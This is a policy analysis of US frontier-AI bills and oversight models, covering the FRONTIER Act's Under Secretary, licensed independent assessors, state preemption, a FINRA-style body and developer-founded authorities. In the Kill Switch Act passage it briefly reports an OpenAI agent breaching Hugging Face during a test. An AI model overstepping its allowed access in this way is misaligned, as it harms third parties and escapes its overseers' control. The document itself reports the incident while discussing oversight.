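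The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* puts the centre's funding at $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The centre could also charge fees to IVOs and large developers, and pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale. That would help it compete with developers for staff, which appointment rules cannot do.

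Two clauses address company influence. Before an outside contractor or fellow does AI work for an agency, that person and the agency's head would have to certify that the work includes no inherently governmental functions. This would stop an engineer on loan from a developer from signing a decision, but not from writing the analysis behind it. The draft would also give officials a source of information that AI companies do not control, by protecting employees who report violations of federal AI law. Employees whose company retaliates would be entitled to reinstatement and double back pay.

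In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that Congress would be replacing state action with federal oversight that does not yet exist (Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought its limits on the states made it harmful overall. Its defenders can point out that the ban would expire automatically and would not affect general laws or rules on how people use AI. But for three years no state counterpart to the federal centre would examine how developers build their models, so fewer people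 would be able to notice if the centre were lenient with developers.

### An official created in a definition

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would move the director's main duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill's list of definitions includes the post and lets the commerce secretary choose who holds it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, this official would write the rules, receive incident reports and license IVOs.

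None of the nine sections in that summary creates an office for the Under Secretary, sets a fixed term or authorises a budget. The bill allows a fee for registering developers, but only to cover the cost of registration. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations, probably with staff borrowed from elsewhere in the Commerce Department. If so, the Commerce Secretary could weaken the Under Secretary's position by taking those staff back.

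The department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. Requiring it for this post would add a public hearing and a second approval, and senators could ask a nominee about past work for developers. Confirmation would not protect the official from dismissal, and the post could stay empty for months while the Senate delayed. A direct appointment is quicker, which matters when the law sets deadlines of 180 days. Congress could get both Senate scrutiny and a quick start by requiring confirmation and naming a career official to serve as acting under secretary until the Senate votes.

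The bill's strongest power would let the secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need that official's agreement. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

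These limits protect a developer fairly well against a hostile secretary, but they do little about one who favors the developer. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary may decide to do nothing. Under the bill, federal officials may restrict a model on those grounds only through his order, so no other federal agency could step in if he declined to act. Congress would receive every order he issued, and it could close part of this gap by also requiring him to explain in writing each referral he turned down.

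### Thresholds that only rise

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The Under Secretary may raise any of these thresholds by regulation but may not lower them.

There is a reasonable case for this. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, including some that pose little danger. Small developers also want to know that an official can't suddenly bring them under the law. But developers keep getting the same ability from less computing. If the amount they need halves every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in two years and 5 × 10²⁵ in three. It would then fall outside the law while being just as dangerous, and only Congress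 could bring it back in.

An Under Secretary could also deliberately narrow the law's scope. If the spending threshold rose from $10 billion to $200 billion, perhaps no developer would need an IVO. The bill makes this harder by requiring the official to aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, take public comments, and wait at least 180 days before a change takes effect. A court could strike down an increase that ignored the evidence, but someone would have to sue, and the developers who escaped the law would have no reason to. A minimum scope written into the statute would be more reliable than a lawsuit.

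### Who licenses the assessors

Every very large developer would have to hire a licensed IVO to assess its risk management at least every six months. This duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that can take on a client. The bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but not for the first licence, so an Under Secretary could postpone the duty indefinitely by never licensing one. A fallback would fix this, such as having the government carry out the assessments itself if no IVO holds a licence after 18 months.

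Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The bill leaves the definition of independence to regulations on conflicts of interest and funding. Some flexibility is sensible, because nobody knows yet what kinds of organisation will apply. But it could also let a lenient Under Secretary accept a consultancy that earns most of its money from AI companies, or a hostile one reject a strict non-profit because its donors made their fortunes in AI.

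The regulations must also provide for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences. The bill does not specify how many experts sit on a panel, how long they serve or whether they may own shares in a developer. The Under Secretary would write those rules and could rewrite them, much as the health secretary could rewrite the vaccine committee's charter. If the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied, outsiders could at least sue over a one-sided panel.

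The developer chooses and pays its IVO, the same arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. The problem is worse when an IVO has few clients. If five developers used four IVOs, at least three of the IVOs would have only one client each and would lose all their assessment income if that client left. The thrift regulator depended far less on Washington Mutual for income. The bill's section on IVOs doesn't stop a developer from switching after a harsh report, although the Under Secretary's regulations could.

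Other clauses guard against capture. The IVO must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot have it softened first. The report must describe any limits on the IVO's access. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to reproduce or check earlier findings. This resembles Gujarat's re-checks, except that the Under Secretary is never required to order one. An IVO loses its licence if the models it verified turn out to fall short, unless it had reported the fault and the developer ignored its advice.

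That last threat matters because the bill removes most of the others. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Supporters can argue, probably rightly, that no insurer would otherwise cover an IVO against a billion-dollar disaster, and that few IVOs would exist without insurance. But a cap on damages would also make the risk insurable, while leaving a careless IVO liable for part of the harm.

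State attorneys general could also sue developers under the bill, but if the federal attorney general sues over the same violation, the state's case must wait and can resume only if a court dismisses the federal case without deciding the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore block state suits by suing first and settling for a small sum. The public would have trouble judging the settlement, because assessments held by the government are exempt from freedom of information requests and developers publish only redacted copies.

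One check is outside the president's control. The head of the Government Accountability Office, who serves a 15-year term and whom only Congress can remove, would report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. The office could not revoke a licence, but it could tell Congress if an Under Secretary was licensing IVOs that were not independent.

### Rewrites and rivals

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte. The new version would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. As introduced, the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks.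 The main change, in an outline that Trahan released on 19 November, is that the bill would override only state laws weaker than its own rules, but she has not published the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Neither account mentions a change in who appoints the Under Secretary.

A federal minimum of this kind protects against both threats. If a president replaced the Under Secretary with someone compliant, or a developer won the Under Secretary over, New York and California could still enforce stricter rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that companies need a single set of rules. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a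 figure that depends on the association's own assumptions. Complying with several sets of rules does cost money, but a few very rich companies can bear that cost more easily than a start-up can, and the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties don't apply to start-ups.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and could pay $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes an odd gap in the bill, which excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others. In July, an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an incident that began inside a test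 with an unreleased model. A second department with its own authority would be a useful safeguard, but it could conflict with the FRONTIER Act's rule that only the commerce secretary may act, and Congress would have to reconcile the two.

A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and would fine developers that don't comply at least $1 million a day (Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025)). The department has laboratories and experience handling secrets. It also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional role, so the old conflict between promoting and regulating a technology could recur with AI. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, which could include a new agency, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by MIRI, a research institute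 concerned about human extinction from AI. Deferring the design lets Congress learn from the first tests, but the department could use the plan to recommend itself as the permanent overseer.

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, create emergency powers and let states adopt stricter rules. The sponsors promise "strong government oversight", but their statement does not specify which agency would provide it (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). They are still asking experts for advice on the text, so this is the easiest of the proposals to improve.

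Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also require an agency. A ban gives officials fewer chances to do favours than a licensing system does, because they can't grant permission. They would still have to decide which systems count as too powerful, and all the pressure would fall on that decision. The agency might also have few defenders in business, since no company would need its approval.

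### Resident examiners and a nuclear-style commission

Some advocates want AI oversight to look more like nuclear regulation. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government scientists and security agencies define hazard levels within six months, each with its own required safeguards. Examiners would then work inside the companies, as federal staff do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would see problems while developers were still making decisions, and a company could not limit them to a short test of a finished model.

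Examiners who share an office with a company's engineers for years may also come to think like them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years at a plant. An AI agency might choose two or three years, because there are few companies and they make attractive job offers, but it would then be moving examiners who had only just learned how a company works.

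A full commission on the nuclear model would no longer have removal protection that courts enforce, but it would operate more openly than an under secretary, an advantage that gets little attention. A 1976 law requires federal agencies headed by several members to hold most of their meetings in public, and it doesn't apply to agencies with a single head. A commissioner who disagrees can also publish a dissent, at least until the president dismisses that person. This makes it harder to change the agency's course quietly, though it can't prevent the change. A commission is slower, however, and can lose its quorum, so its chair should have the power to stop a dangerous model in an emergency, with a vote of the members soon afterwards.

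### The votes in Congress

| Proposal | Who would hold the main power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Director of the testing centre | Draft; the FRONTIER Act grew out of it |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Under Secretary, and the commerce secretary in emergencies | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Department of Homeland Security | In committee |
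| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Sent to committee in September 2025, not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | Not yet clear | Outline only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A required agency | Proposed, not enacted |

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

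Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need the support of 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes bipartisan interest but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

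The new majority also has a reason to write a more rigid statute, because its members would be handing power to an administration they distrust. Moe expects detailed mandates and a larger role for courts in that situation. The majority can't give a regulator enforceable removal protection, so it may rely more on the states. This would explain some of the interest in a federal minimum, although many Democrats would want stricter state laws anyway.

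### What FINRA's rules would mean for AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. The Treasury has also backed a plan for an industry-linked body. Whether such a body could resist its largest members depends on details of FINRA that are easy to overlook when comparing the two.

FINRA's board has 22 governors, with eleven from outside the industry, ten from inside it, and FINRA's chief executive. When everyone attends, a majority takes twelve votes, so the industry governors and the chief executive can't win a vote by themselves. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, with three seats for small firms, one for medium-sized firms and three for large ones. Governors serve three-year terms.

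FINRA's by-laws, not Congress, set these numbers, including a range of 16 to 25 governors. The Securities Exchange Act requires only that members have fair representation and that at least one director represent companies and investors without being tied to a broker. Changing the by-laws requires a vote of FINRA's members and SEC approval. Members changed them in 2007, when FINRA's predecessor merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Each firm received $35,000 as part of the deal, and some small firms protested that they would lose influence over the board. A private body can therefore be restructured too, in this case with the consent of the firms it regulates.

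Industry seats would work differently in AI. FINRA has more than 3,000 member brokerage firms, and the small ones often want different rules from Wall Street banks. If five AI developers shared ten industry seats, they would probably all support a rule that kept newcomers out. Reserving seats for small developers and for businesses that buy AI would help. The outside governors would matter most, and a statute should specify who chooses them, since a board that picks its own outsiders can pick people who will agree with it.

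FINRA gets most of its money from member fees, which are based on each firm's revenue, staff and trading. It accounts for fines separately, so its managers have less reason to impose them to raise money. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to belong, so they can't leave as Washington Mutual could have left the thrift regulator. An AI body would need the same compulsory membership, which only a legislature can provide.

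The SEC supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit its rule changes to the SEC, which can reject most of them or amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. The SEC can also overturn FINRA's penalties and remove a governor who abuses the position or fails without good reason to enforce the rules. This supervision keeps FINRA answerable to the public, and an AI version would need a similar supervisor to be answerable in the same way. The SEC has thousands of employees and a budget of around $2 billion. The obvious candidate to supervise an AI version, the federal testing centre, has about half a per cent of that budget.

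FINRA has made serious mistakes even with the SEC overseeing it. Allen Stanford ran a fraud of about $7 billion that collapsed in 2009. A committee of FINRA's board later found that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. But the SEC's Fort Worth office had suspected Stanford since 1997, so the case counts as much against the public regulator as against the private one, and it shows that two overseers can both fail if each is slow to act on what it knows.

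### A body the developers found themselves

Press reports also describe SAFA, an authority that developers would found themselves. Founders can usually rewrite their own charter, however strict it is. A government could not easily fill such a body with its allies, but the body's largest member might dominate it without breaking a rule. The charter would need to specify who can amend it, what happens to a member that leaves, and whether staff can publish a finding over a member's objection.

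Nuclear power has a useful precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit plants and grade them confidentially. Utilities had strong reasons to take it seriously, because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all and poor grades could raise a plant's insurance costs. Yet the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The utility replaced its top managers only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant in 1987. Peer pressure worked better once a public regulator had shown that it could close a plant.

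AI developers also fear that a disaster at a rival would turn the public against them. But they compete much harder than local electricity companies did, and a developer that slows down may lose customers for good. This makes a voluntary agreement fragile. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September, commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it has no legal force. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, welcomed such efforts but argued that the public could be at risk if even one company backed out of its promises, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

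The FTC might still act against a developer that broke its promise, and it would have an easy case if the developer had advertised an audit it never had. But the president can now dismiss the commissioners who would bring that case, and he may not want the accord, which is his own project, to fail in court.

### Public standards and private assessors

The law professor Stavros Gadinis favours setting standards outside government because technical experts can revise a standard in weeks and a private body does not lose its leadership whenever the White House changes hands. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes a related case for IVOs. It argues that Congress funding the federal centre to run the tests would not be enough, because adequate tests do not exist yet, and that a market for licensed assessors would attract money and talent to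 develop them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the same gap but is more cautious. It comments on OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, whose audits and risk evaluations depend on methods that nobody has developed. If audits become compulsory before sound methods exist, assessors will have to improvise, and the developers they work for will have the most say in how. Paying for research into tests first and making audits compulsory as the methods mature would combine the two views, but developers could always say the methods are not ready.

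Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, and each company would have to buy the services of one of them. Competition among regulators should encourage better methods. Because companies might choose the most lenient regulator, Hadfield and Clark would have the government withdraw the licence of any regulator that misses its targets. The FRONTIER Act also provides for this.

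This reply works well for frequent harms and less well for rare ones. Suppose each lenient IVO has one client, with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and each strict IVO has one client with a 0.2 per cent chance. After five years, about 95 per cent of the lenient IVOs and 99 per cent of the strict ones would have clean records. A licensing office that waited for catastrophes could hardly tell the two kinds apart. It would have to judge them on smaller incidents and its own tests, so the government needs technical staff even if private firms do most of the verification.

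Dean Ball, who co-wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed in 2025 that developers could volunteer for certification by a government-authorised private body in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This gives companies a reason to join, and a government without the votes for compulsory rules might still be able to pass this scheme. But a certificate that blocks lawsuits is worth a great deal of money, so developers have more to gain from a lenient certifier.

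Advocates of binding public standards would keep the central decisions with the state. On 18 November California published recommendations under which the state would set minimum standards, independent testers would check models throughout training and use, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). Hadfield was one of the advisers, which is consistent with her market proposal, where the government also decides what counts as safe enough. Illinois has already passed a law requiring annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new requirements of this kind.

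Amodei published his own outline on 30 November. He wants compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, access for evaluators similar to that of employees, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. The proposal would constrain Anthropic, but it might constrain a rival with weaker safeguards more, so lawmakers should judge it on its merits rather than on Amodei's apparent sacrifice.

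Unlike Ball, he would keep companies liable for harm even when they have followed every safety rule. This could lead to more lawsuits over expensive mistakes after the regulator had approved a model, and small developers would be hurt most. It would also preserve judges and juries as a check that can't be dismissed by a president or hired by a developer.
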